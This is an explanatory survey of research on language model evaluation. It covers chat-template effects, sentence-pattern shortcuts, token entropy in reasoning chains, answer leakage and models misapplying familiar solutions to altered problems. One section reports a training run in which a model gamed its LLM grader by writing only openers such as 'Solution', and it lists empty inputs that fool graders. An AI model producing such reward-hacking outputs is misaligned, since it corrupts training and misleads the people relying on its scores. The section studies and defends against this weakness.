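The rate of repetition also depends heavily on the prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) gave ten open models near-random strings of 40 tokens and estimated how often this led to extreme repetition or an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. They generated the strings from the vocabulary of either the tested model or a small separate model. Nemotron Nano 9B wrote at least 20,000 tokens for 54.5% of strings from its own vocabulary but only 0.9% of strings from Qwen3-0.6B's, though both sets would look like gibberish to a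 person. Eshra and colleagues conclude that changing the set of prompts changes what is measured, so the two figures are estimates of different failure rates.

### The same words inside a chat template

When Kwon and Zou put their openings inside the standard chat template, the models often replied with a short question. After "Let's think step by step.", for example, the reply might be a question about what the user would like to think through. That is sensible when the user has not named a problem, but it reveals little about which subjects the model would otherwise write about.

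They also asked each of 14 models 50 times for a metaphor about time. With the template, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, the models also compared time to mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows.

Only the template markers around the request differed between the two conditions, so each model has at least two priors over metaphors, and neither is more genuine than the other. The prior without the template is a better guide to what the model can produce, and the prior with it is a better guide to what a chatbot's users will see.

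### Formats that raise one score and lower another

In 2021, Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick reported that models learning a task from a few examples did about as well with irrelevant instructions as with relevant ones. Since then, developers have trained models on large collections of instructions, usually in a fixed format, and removing that format can now change accuracy a lot.

Yun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on instructions inside a chat template, then tested the resulting model with the template and without it.

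| Benchmark | Task | With template | Without template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 39.4% | 23.9% |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 30.9% | 16.5% |
| MMLU | Broad multiple-choice exam | 48.7% | 48.8% |
| WSC273 | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 74.0% | 79.1% |
| WebQuestions | Factual questions | 3.5% | 8.9% |
| HumanEval | Completing computer code | 16.5% | 30.5% |

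The template helped most with maths and following instructions. Another copy of the model, trained on the same instructions without chat formatting, scored 43.6% on GSM8K with a bare prompt. The gain in maths therefore seems to come from using the same format in training and testing, and the template itself may add nothing.

That explanation does not work for HumanEval, where the copy trained without formatting scored only 12.8%. HumanEval prompts are unfinished code, so removing a familiar template may help by returning the model to plain text continuation. Yun and colleagues did not test this.

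*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) compared three formats on maths problems: a maths-specific prompt inside the chat template, the template alone, and the bare question. Instruction-tuned models did best with the maths-specific prompt and lost accuracy without the template, while some base models may do better with the bare question. Such comparisons need many runs, because accuracy on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points between runs that differed only in their random seed. AIME 2024 has only 30 competition problems, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points.

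### Less variety inside the template

The news items that turned mostly to science inside the template came from one of nine tasks on which Yun and colleagues measured variety. For six of the tasks, such as finishing a story, they collected ten answers to each of 512 prompts. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated:

variety = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over all pairs of answers to the same prompt

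This measure is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing. For news, travel tips and book recommendations, the measure was the entropy of the topics, places or titles in 1,024 answers.

Across five models, variety was lower with the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. With Llama 3 8B, variety fell from 0.38 to 0.19 on one set of stories, and the entropy of its book recommendations fell from 4.03 to 1.49. The model's next-token predictions were also more confident over the first 50 tokens of its answers.

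Yun and colleagues tried two intermediate formats to find out which part of the template caused this. One kept the template's layout but replaced its markers with meaningless ones, and the other put only the plain words "user" and "assistant" around the instruction. Both produced less variety than the bare instruction. Anything that looks like a conversation with an assistant therefore seems to reduce variety somewhat, even without the template's special tokens.

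Simple remedies only partly worked. Raising the temperature increased variety less with the template than without it. Asking a Llama model to be creative raised the variety of its stories only from 0.33 to 0.34, compared with 0.48 for the bare prompt. The same request raised the entropy of its travel tips from 2.10 to 3.51, above the bare prompt's 3.13, but lowered the entropy of its book recommendations from 2.15 to 0.95.

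Some of the extra variety may be worthless, because off-topic answers also raise this measure. In a separate test, a reward model gave higher quality scores to answers written with the template than to those written without it. Lower variety also doesn't matter when a request has only one right answer, as a maths problem does, but someone who asks for a random news item presumably does not want science every time.

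Developers may be able to avoid part of this trade-off. The copy of Llama 3.2 3B trained without chat formatting produced more variety than the templated copy on eight of the nine tasks, and the reward model also rated its answers higher.

### Answers that follow the sentence pattern

Grammar can act as a format too. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models associate a sequence of parts of speech (such as adverb, verb, name, verb) with a particular kind of answer. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia and gave each kind of fact its own sentence pattern. For example, every sentence linking a place to its country followed one pattern, and every sentence linking a work to its genre followed another.

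They then kept the pattern but replaced the words with synonyms, antonyms or random words with the same parts of speech. They also tried a paraphrase with a different pattern. They repeated all these tests with the pattern of another kind of fact, such as asking for a country in a sentence built for genres. The table gives the accuracy of the instruction-tuned models in percent.

| Model and pattern | Training wording | Synonyms | Antonyms | Random words | Paraphrase |
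|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, usual pattern | 93 | 91 | 90 | 24 | 53 |
| 1B, another fact's pattern | 42 | 40 | 41 | 25 | 44 |
| 7B, usual pattern | 92 | 91 | 90 | 22 | 75 |
| 7B, another fact's pattern | 51 | 43 | 49 | 27 | 63 |
| 13B, usual pattern | 94 | 93 | 93 | 13 | 84 |
| 13B, another fact's pattern | 40 | 42 | 56 | 24 | 50 |

When words in a question were replaced with their antonyms, the models still gave the answer they had learned about 90% of the time, even though a question like "Where is Paris undefined?" has no sensible answer. They gave it much less often when the replacements were random words. The sentence pattern alone was rarely enough, so the paper's best-known example, in which a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", is unusual.

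The drop with another fact's pattern is also hard to call an error, because the pattern was one of the few clues the model had to which fact a sentence was about. The training sentences were deliberately vague, as in "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", so the wording didn't indicate whether the answer should be a country or a continent.

Shaib and colleagues also tested models without this special training, using the instruction templates of a public dataset. When the templates were reworded with synonyms, GPT-4o scored 69% at classifying the sentiment of tweets if the original template had worked for the same tweet, and 36% if it had failed. This is weak evidence for an effect of grammar, because a reworded version of a failed instruction is likely to fail too. The samples also seem to have been very small, since all of Llama 4 Maverick's scores on this task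 are close to multiples of one sixth or one ninth. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because they could not confirm that the dataset was in either model's training data.

They recommend more varied sentence patterns within each subject in the training data, but did not test whether this helps. They also did not test reasoning models.

### Graders that accept an empty answer

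Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers during reinforcement learning. The grader receives a question, the correct answer and a response, and marks the response correct if it matches the answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness in this method that the team discovered when one of its training runs collapsed. The model being trained had stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the grader, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking as correct.

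They then tested ten empty responses on five sets of questions, three of them mathematical. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon, and the other six were openers, including "Solution" in four languages. None contains an answer, so accepting any of them is an error.

| Grader | Average acceptance | Highest acceptance | Response and dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | Blank space, AIME |
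| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | "Thought process:", GSM8K; "Solution", AIME |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | "Solution", MATH |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | Blank space, MATH |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | "Thought process:", AIME |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |

The blank space is a null input for the grader, and accepting it shows a bias towards "yes", like a preference for option B in a multiple-choice exam. Tests on ordinary responses do not reveal this bias. Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts on real answers agreed closely with human verdicts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and the score is corrected for chance.

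Having the grader reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably reduce acceptance of empty responses. It lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Removing the question, so that the grader saw only the response and the correct answer, worked much better in maths. Qwen2.5-72B's average fell from 87.6% to 0% on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. One possible explanation is that when the grader sees the question, it solves it, finds that its solution matches the correct answer, and outputs "yes" without checking the response. On NaturalReasoning, which has broader questions, the average fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and Zhao and colleagues warn that outside maths, graders often need the question.

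Their main remedy was further training. They had GPT-4o mini write 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled it an incorrect response. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on these and 160,000 ordinary grading examples. The new grader accepted the empty responses 0.1% of the time on average, and the highest rate for any one response on any one dataset was 2.9%, although none of the ten responses was among the added sentences. Its agreement with people was 0.90, so it had not simply learned to reject more answers. The added examples contained only the beginnings of solutions, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether phrases that usually come later, such as a claim that the solution has been checked, could also fool graders.

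## Why a confident token need not depend on the problem

A model's confidence in a token is separate from whether the token depends on the problem. An opener such as "Thought process:" suits any maths problem, so a model can be almost certain of writing it before reading the question. It can be just as certain when it copies a number from the question, which does depend on the problem. Studies of chains of thought often measure how confident a model is in each token, and some use this to infer which tokens matter to the reasoning.

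### Four kinds of token

Suppose a model has to solve x² − 37x + 300 = 0. The table gives made-up probabilities for four tokens in its solution. Given the problem, the model splits its probability between only two tokens at each position. The last column is the log-ratio of the two probabilities.

| Token | With the problem | Without it | Entropy with the problem | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
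| "37", copied from the equation | 98% | 1% | 0.14 bits | +6.6 bits |
| The last word of "step by step" | 98% | 98% | 0.14 bits | 0 bits |
| "Factor", when the alternative is the quadratic formula | 50% | 2% | 1 bit | +4.6 bits |
| "So", when the alternative is "thus" | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Entropy measures how spread out the model's prediction is when it is given the problem. To test whether a token depends on the problem, we have to compare that prediction with the one the model would make without the problem, so low entropy alone doesn't show dependence. Suppose a model solving an equation gives high probability to the answer "37" and to the last word of "step by step". Without the equation, the probability of "37" would fall, but the probability of "step" would stay high.

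It is therefore a mistake to treat low entropy as a sign that the model worked something out from the problem, or high entropy as a sign that it is choosing between ways to solve it.

### Where the uncertainty falls

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had Qwen3-8B solve AIME competition problems and measured the entropy of more than a million tokens of its reasoning. About half (50.64%) had an entropy below 0.01, which means the leading token had a probability of at least about 99.9%. A fifth had an entropy above 0.672, which is roughly the entropy of an even choice between two tokens if the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual.

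Among frequent tokens, those with the highest average entropy were mostly connectives, such as "wait", "however" and "thus", or words that introduce an assumption, such as "suppose". The tokens with the lowest average entropy were word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contribute almost nothing to the total entropy.

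Wang and colleagues called the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" and interpreted them as the points that determine which line of reasoning a model follows. In the first of two supporting experiments, they changed the temperature separately for tokens above and below the 0.672 threshold. Lowering the temperature hurt accuracy more when applied to the high-entropy tokens. Raising it hurt accuracy more when applied to the low-entropy tokens, where it could produce nonsense. The result of raising the temperature would be likely whatever the high-entropy tokens do, because a higher temperature on low-entropy tokens corrupts copied numbers and word endings.

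The second experiment used reinforcement learning but updated the model only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Qwen3-8B did about as well as with ordinary training, and the 32-billion-parameter version did better, by 11.0 points on AIME 2025 and 7.7 on AIME 2024. Training on the other 80% instead made results much worse. High-entropy tokens therefore matter a lot for training, but the experiment doesn't test whether the choice at each one depends on the problem. The selected tokens could include many choices between "so" and "thus" that make no difference.

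Reinforcement learning also left most of the pattern unchanged. Wang and colleagues compared the 14-billion-parameter model before and after training and found that 86.7% of the high-entropy positions were the same.

### Splitting entropy into scaffold and content

Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, argue that token entropy mixes three questions. The first is whether to write a *scaffold token*, meaning a connective or formatting token such as "wait", "thus" or a line break. The others are which scaffold token to write and which content token to write. If s is the total probability of all scaffold tokens, the entropy splits exactly:

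H = H_b(s) + s × H_scaffold + (1 − s) × H_content

Here H_b(s) = −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂ (1 − s) is the uncertainty about whether the next token will be scaffold. H_scaffold is the entropy among scaffold tokens after rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1, and H_content is the same quantity for all other tokens.

Suppose that, at the start of a sentence, a model gives "so" a probability of 25%, "thus" 25% and "x" 50%. Then s is 0.5 and H_b(s) is 1 bit. The choice between "so" and "thus" has an entropy of 1 bit but arises only half the time, so it adds 0.5 bits. The content adds nothing because "x" is the only candidate, so the total is 1.5 bits. In the middle of an equation, the same model might give "12" and "25" a probability of 50% each. The total is then 1 bit, all of it about content. Ranking positions by total entropy would put the start of the sentence above the equation, although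 only the equation involves any doubt about the maths.

Papamichalis and Ruane applied the formula to small models processing written solutions to GSM8K's school maths problems. Their scaffold list contains 71 connectives plus formatting tokens. The first three columns of figures divide each model's average entropy, and the last gives the share of the highest-entropy fifth of positions that they attribute to scaffold choices. All figures are percentages.

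| Model | Whether to write scaffold | Which scaffold | Which content | Scaffold share of the top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 7.8 | 6.3 | 86.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.8 | 7.7 | 73.5 | 20.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1 | 14.7 | 67.2 | 27.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 19.4 | 20.9 | 59.7 | 41.4 |

The distilled model was trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Across the maths-trained and distilled models, scaffold made up 26% to 41% of the top fifth. In the distilled model, only 60% of the positions in the top fifth by total entropy were also in the top fifth by content entropy.

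Even in that model, content accounts for most of the high-entropy positions. This is compatible with the word lists in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, which rank tokens by average entropy, so a connective can top a list and still make up a small part of the high-entropy set.

The percentages depend on which tokens count as scaffold, and "content" means any token not on that list. The models have at most 3 billion parameters, and the tests cover two maths datasets. The released models also differ in more than the training step indicated by their names, so something other than maths training or distillation may have caused the rise down the table.

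### Connectives that steer the reasoning

Connectives may, however, be where a model settles its strategy, since "wait" tends to lead to a check and "thus" to a conclusion. To test this, Papamichalis and Ruane measured the mutual information between the connective that the distilled model wrote and the first content token after it. They found 1.16 bits, slightly more than the one bit in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, so connectives do help predict what comes next. Some of the link could be grammatical, because "since" and "therefore" suit different next words, and the figure doesn't measure whether the final answer would change with a different connective.

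*Beyond the Opening* (2026) varied the first token of the reasoning between one that usually begins long reasoning and one that usually begins short reasoning, and kept the text after it the same. Most of the difference in the model's predictions occurred at a small fraction of later positions.

A token can therefore influence the reasoning without depending on the problem. For example, a model may write "wait" regardless of the question and still go on to find a real mistake.

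Papamichalis and Ruane also tested whether their split is useful in training, and found no benefit. In six reinforcement learning runs on versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, entropy hardly changed, so there was little change to divide between scaffold and content. They then compared training with no entropy bonus, a bonus for content entropy and a bonus for total entropy. The models solved 39.6%, 38.0% and 43.2% of problems, respectively, at least once in eight attempts, and these differences were well within chance variation.

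Most of these runs could provide little evidence either way because the models solved only 3% to 9% of problems on a single attempt. In most groups of attempts, every answer was wrong, so the model had nothing to learn from. Papamichalis and Ruane say a more informative test would use a model that solves more than 30%, but they have not run this test.

### Disagreement over what entropy marks

Researchers still use entropy in different ways. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines high-entropy positions as decision points. *ERPO* (2026) uses entropy to choose which tokens to prioritise in training, but notes that high entropy does not necessarily mean the possible continuations differ in meaning.

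*Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) cautions that entropy can be high just because a model is choosing between near-synonyms, such as "company" and "company's". It therefore uses entropy only to find candidate positions, then replaces the token at each one and generates new continuations to test whether the change matters. This measures a token's influence on later text, which is different from both its entropy and its dependence on the problem.

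In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) identified planning by its wording. They collected three- to five-word phrases that recur across many successful solutions, such as "let's try a different approach", and labelled every token in them a planning token. Most planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Many of the other high-entropy tokens seemed to be variations in phrasing or calculation.

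The second figure is low partly because planning phrases are rare. They would make up a small share of the high-entropy tokens even if all of them had high entropy. The method selects phrases for fitting many problems. It can find the standard steps of a reasoning template, but it does not test whether a model uses them when the problem requires them.

*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) compares a token's entropy with how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier text. The two measures generally peak in different places, and a model can be uncertain about the next token while attending to only a few earlier ones. *Visual-OPSD* (2026) measures dependence more directly by comparing predictions with and without extra visual context. The predictions differ on content words but hardly at all on connectives.

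*Fork-Think with Confidence* (Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues, 2026) seems to find the opposite of the pattern in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*. Its method generates the start of a solution, finds the token where the model is least confident, generates 32 continuations from there and takes the most common answer. It most often chose variables, operators and digits, and 83% of the chosen points on AIME 2024 were inside a key step or right after one.

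Their formula may explain this. It averages the log-probabilities of the ten most likely tokens and picks the position with the lowest average. For ten equally likely tokens, that average is −2.3. If one token has a probability of 99.91% and the other nine have 0.01% each, it is about −8.3. If the code follows the formula, the method picks the positions where the model is *most* confident, and one would expect to find digits and operators there. The choice of position also made no difference in one comparison, where DeepSeek-8B scored 86.0% on AIME 2024 whether the method branched at the lowest average, the highest average or the highest entropy.

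Another approach is to delete part of the reasoning and see whether the model can still answer. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (Candussio, Scalena and colleagues, 2026) notes that some researchers recommend deleting low-entropy text and others recommend keeping it, and compares both with random deletion on six models. When at least half of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME 2025 was deleted, keeping random sentences preserved 78% to 90% of its accuracy. Keeping the highest-entropy sentences preserved 60% to 89%, and keeping the lowest-entropy ones 40% to 79%. No selection by entropy significantly beat random selection for any of the six models.

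With single tokens, keeping the low-entropy ones did help in maths, but not in other subjects. Candussio and colleagues traced this to numbers. Digits tend to have low entropy because there are few candidates once the context calls for one, but they carry much of a maths problem's content. The researchers checked this explanation by restoring the activations that the kept tokens had in the full chain. Keeping only numbers then beat keeping low-entropy tokens in general, while keeping low-entropy tokens other than numbers did worse than a random selection. In maths, a rule that discards confident tokens as redundant would therefore discard many that depend on the problem.

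### Phrases that go with a confident answer

The wording of the reasoning may also affect a model's confidence in its final answer. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, tested seven models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions from five datasets. After each chain of thought, they added "So, the answer is" and recorded the probability of the option the model chose. They used regression to predict this probability from how often sequences of one to five words appeared in the reasoning.

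For a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, confidence was higher when the reasoning contained "option", "answer", "options hmm" or "answer wait let", and lower when it contained "perhaps", "stuck", "subtract" or "km upstream". In a separate regression that predicted whether the answer was correct, all of these terms had zero weight. Meaningless repetitions such as "option option" and "step step" were also linked to confidence in several models.

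A link between a phrase and confidence doesn't mean the phrase causes the confidence. "Km upstream" comes from maths problems about boats, so the regression may partly reflect the difference between maths questions and the others.

Ozaki and colleagues therefore told the models to avoid five of the confidence-raising sequences. This narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy in six of the seven models and left it unchanged in the other. They also told the models to use the sequences, and report that this made the models more overconfident. But their figures show that the gap narrowed in five of the seven models, which suggests that the instructions affected the reasoning in some other way. Penalising the sequences as the model writes is a better test because it needs no instruction. The penalty reduced the gap in several models with little effect on accuracy, whereas banning the sequences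 outright sometimes lowered accuracy substantially.

### How the problem leaks back in

The natural way to measure how much each token depends on the problem is to take a finished chain of thought, delete the problem, and recalculate each token's probability given the reasoning before it. However, the reasoning usually restates the problem, so deleting the original does not fully remove its information.

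Suppose the model wrote: "We need to solve x² − 37x + 300 = 0. The roots add up to 37 and multiply to 300, so they are 12 and 25." The first "37" might have a probability of 98% with the problem in the prompt and 1% without it, a log-ratio of +6.6 bits. By the second "37", the equation is already in the text, so the probabilities might be 99% and 97%, or +0.03 bits. For "25", both probabilities might be 99%, or 0 bits. By this measure the answer appears not to depend on the problem, although a different equation would have led to different roots.

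The log-ratios of all the tokens add up to the log-ratio of the whole chain, because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. But each piece of information counts only toward the score of the first token that reveals it. A score near zero late in the chain therefore means only that the problem adds little information beyond what the model has already written.

*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) reports that when models answered questions from passages, removing the written reasoning changed more answers than removing all the passages in 8 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. For Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA, removing the reasoning changed 44.8% of answers, while removing the passages changed 24.0%. The other 76% may still have depended on the passages, because the reasoning can already contain what the passages said. For two Qwen3 models, the last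 line of the reasoning alone gave scores within 2 points of the full text, but this does not show whether the answer was already determined before the model wrote that line.

One control is to delete both the problem and the reasoning, let the model write a new chain, and compare the final answers. This prevents the original reasoning from leaking facts about the problem, but the two chains no longer match token by token. Another control is to keep the original chain and replace the facts it restates from the problem with placeholders.

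In *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took 1% of a dataset for teaching models to use software tools, shuffled the responses among the requests, and fine-tuned a copy of a model on the result. The copy could learn phrases that suit any request, such as "Based on the user's request", but not how to work out a response from its request, because the two no longer matched. They then tested both models on correctly matched pairs, labelling a token boilerplate if the copy predicted it at least as well as the original model did, and a reasoning token otherwise. Llama 3 8B averaged 59.3% on four tool-use benchmarks after training that gave more weight to reasoning tokens, compared with 52.5% after ordinary fine-tuning.

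This method does not stop the leak either. In these responses, the model names a tool in its reasoning and then repeats the name in a command. The first mention makes the repetition easy to predict even if the response is paired with the wrong request, and Ye and colleagues accept that such tokens could count as non-reasoning.

### Removing restated answers

Answers can leak through the reasoning in the same way, as Papamichalis and Ruane found in their own results. They had models solve maths problems, deleted the final boxed answer, kept part of the reasoning, and asked the models to answer again from what was left. At first, the end of the reasoning seemed to matter most. On GSM8K, the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 75.1% with the last half of its reasoning and 75.5% with all of it.

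However, models often state the answer in a sentence before they put it in a box. The last half of the reasoning still contained the correct answer in 83% of cases, so the model could copy it. Papamichalis and Ruane then deleted every restatement of the correct answer, along with the final sentence, and repeated the test. The table gives the distilled model's accuracy when each method kept half of the tokens. *Surprisal* measures how improbable a token was when the model wrote it, and content surprisal covers only the content tokens.

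| Text kept | Before the deletion | After the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Whole chain | 75.5% | 41.2% |
| Last half | 75.1% | 39.1% |
| Random continuous block | 61.6% | 40.5% |
| First half | 40.8% | 34.4% |
| Tokens with the highest content surprisal | 52.0% | 12.0% |
| Random scattered tokens | 38.7% | 12.4% |
| Tokens with the highest total surprisal | 20.2% | 8.3% |

After restated answers were removed, keeping the last half of the tokens worked no better than keeping a random continuous block of the same length. Choosing tokens by content surprisal had looked much better than choosing them at random, but that advantage disappeared when the model kept half the tokens, though it remained when the model kept three quarters. No method that scored individual tokens beat a random continuous block in any of these tests.

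The end of the chain still helped an instruction-tuned Qwen model, which scored 48.5% with the last half and 24.2% with a random block. The late reasoning therefore contained something useful besides the answer.

Papamichalis and Ruane note that earlier studies of compression, including the one by Candussio and colleagues, did not remove restated answers. If a chain repeats its answer several times, a random selection of its sentences may well include the answer, which could be one reason random selection did so well.

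The 34-point drop for the whole chain is a rough estimate of how much the model copied. Searching for the answer as a string misses paraphrases, so some copying may remain. Deleting the final sentence can also remove a real step of the calculation, which would make the estimate too high.

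## Applying a familiar solution to a problem that has been changed

Two cars start from cities 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h. They meet after 300 / (60 + 70) hours, or about 2 hours and 18 minutes. If they drive away from each other instead, they never meet. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, gave OpenAI's reasoning model o1 the second version, and it answered wrongly. They attribute such errors to the model reproducing a familiar solution procedure whether or not the problem calls for it. Researchers in this field call such a procedure a *reasoning template*.

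### Memorised answers, methods and templates

A template is different from a memorised answer. If the speeds were 40 and 60 km/h, a model that had only memorised the original answer would be wrong, but one that had learned to divide the distance by the sum of the speeds would correctly answer 3 hours. Both models would be wrong if the cars' directions were reversed.

Reusing a method is often right. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* separates "patterned" tasks, where one procedure works for every item, from "adaptive" tasks, where the solver must choose a procedure for each item. Its main example of a patterned task is deciding whether two numbers in a company's reports refer to the same fact. The solver finds each number, works out what it measures, matches the names and dates, and compares the results. Qwen3-8B learned this task from worked examples and then from reinforcement learning on questions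 with known answers. Using a tenth as many worked examples made almost no difference, and neither did corrupting a quarter of them. The model therefore seems to have learned the procedure more than the content of the examples, although the reinforcement learning may have partly made up for the missing or corrupted examples.

A model may keep using a familiar solution after the condition that justified it has been removed. To test for this, researchers take a well-known problem that models can solve, change one condition so that the usual solution fails, and compare accuracy on the two versions. Unlike the linguistics puzzles with a deleted example, the changed problem is still complete and usually has its own answer. A drop in accuracy does not prove that the model followed a template, because the changed version may be harder or ambiguous, or its answer key may be wrong. A wrong answer that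 matches the original solution is stronger evidence that it did.

### Altered puzzles and contest problems

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calls this tendency *reasoning rigidity* and introduces 164 altered problems to measure it. Eighty of them are puzzles based on ten familiar ideas. In the famous version of one puzzle, a new car arrives at an infinite car park that is full, and every car has to move. In the altered version, the car park is only partly full, so the attendant can just point to an empty space.

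The table compares models with and without long reasoning. "Noticed" is the share of attempts whose opening paragraphs reflected the puzzle's actual conditions, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. All figures are percentages.

| Models, without → with long reasoning | Correct, without → with | Noticed, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7 → 37.2 | 84.2 → 96.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5 → 38.0 | 86.2 → 97.4 |
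| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 → 52.8 | 89.3 → 79.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 54.0 → 50.6 | 80.0 → 97.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9 → 65.6 | 94.1 → 94.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 30.2 → 38.4 | 73.0 → 97.7 |

With long reasoning, the Qwen3 models identified the conditions more often but solved far fewer puzzles. One puzzle changes the famous rabbit-breeding problem, whose solution is the Fibonacci sequence, by making the first pair "permanently infertile". A model without long reasoning concluded that the number of rabbits stays the same. A reasoning model rejected that reading as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary, and produced the Fibonacci sequence. Reasoning made no difference to Gemini, however, and QwQ did better than the model it was built on.

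The other 84 problems come from AIME and from MATH500, a set of competition problems. With long reasoning, Qwen3-32B solved 72.8% of the original AIME problems and 29.6% of the altered ones. On MATH500 its accuracy was 85.5% and 30.6%. These drops are less trustworthy than the puzzle results because the answer key contains errors. Of the six altered problems that Jang and colleagues print as samples, three are faulty:

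- One lists −1 as a solution to an equation in which −1 would mean dividing by zero.
- Another gives 1/36 as the smallest possible value of a fraction that can be as small as 1/84.
- A third asks for a minimum that does not exist, because one variable can get ever closer to 1 but never reach it.

A model that solved these problems properly would get no credit.

Jang and colleagues looked for where the reasoning went wrong by comparing each paragraph of it with two reference solutions, one for the original problem and one for the altered version. Their *contamination ratio* is the share of paragraphs closer in meaning to the original solution than to the altered one. Accuracy hardly changed until this ratio reached about 40%, then fell sharply. In attempts that ended in a wrong answer, the ratio rose as the reasoning went on, so the model often began with the problem as written and drifted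 towards the familiar one. The researchers describe three ways this happens: a model may keep reinterpreting a plain sentence, assume that the input contains a mistake, or follow only part of the instructions.

They propose an algorithm that automatically restates the problem, but give no results for it. They tested two simpler remedies on Qwen3-32B. Cutting its reasoning off after 2,000 tokens raised accuracy on altered AIME problems from 29.6% to 51.5%, but lowered it on the originals from 72.8% to 28.7%. Adding a note that the problem had no typing errors worked better. The best of three wordings raised accuracy on the altered problems to 42.6% without lowering it on the originals. Long reasoning does not always cause these errors, since o4-mini's accuracy on altered MATH500 problems rose from 26.5% at its lowest reasoning setting to 38.5% at its highest.

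A model's choice of procedure can also depend on details irrelevant to the problem. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) studies models trained on a mixture of straightforward and backtracking solutions. Starting the reasoning with a different word, such as "Let" or "To", could change its structure, length and accuracy on the same question. The models' choice of strategy correlated with irrelevant wording rather than with the problem's structure. They backtracked too much on factual questions and too little on arithmetic with unusual rules.

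### School problems with one phrase changed

The problem about the two cars comes from RoR-Bench, a test that Yan and colleagues built from 158 pairs of text problems in Chinese, most at elementary school level. Seventeen people collected the original problems and changed a condition in each so that it needed a different kind of solution. Changing only the numbers was not enough. Each model tried every problem five times, and GPT-4o graded the answers.

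The last two columns give the results when the prompt began with a statement that the problem was correct and an instruction to answer it literally. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Original | Altered | Original, with statement | Altered, with statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 86.1 | 26.3 |
| o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 86.2 | 41.0 |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.0 | 24.9 | 87.1 | 31.0 |
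| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.9 | 20.9 | 44.4 | 31.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9 | 26.6 | 79.0 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 26.8 | 72.4 | 35.4 |

The average drop across all the models was 52 points. Models did worst on the 32 altered problems that have no solution, such as finding the odd ball with an inaccurate balance. None of the nine models that Yan and colleagues highlight recognised more than 14% of these as unsolvable, and DeepSeek-R1 recognised 3%. Expecting a solution is a reasonable prior because textbook problems nearly always have one, but the wording of these problems ruled one out.

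### Reading an odd problem as a typing error

The best defence of these models is that they may be answering the question the user probably meant to ask. People make typing mistakes, and asking when two cars will meet makes little sense if they are driving apart.

Suppose that for every person who really wants to know about cars driving apart, 10,000 mean to ask the ordinary question, and 1 in 500 of those writes the wrong direction by mistake. There are then 20 mistakes for every sincere question, so answering the ordinary question is the better guess. The same reasoning would justify reading "otters" as "others" in a decoded sentence. Now suppose the user adds that the problem is correct and should be taken literally. If people who mean what they wrote are 200 times as likely to add this as people who made a slip, the odds change from 20 to 1 in favour of a mistake to 10 to 1 against.

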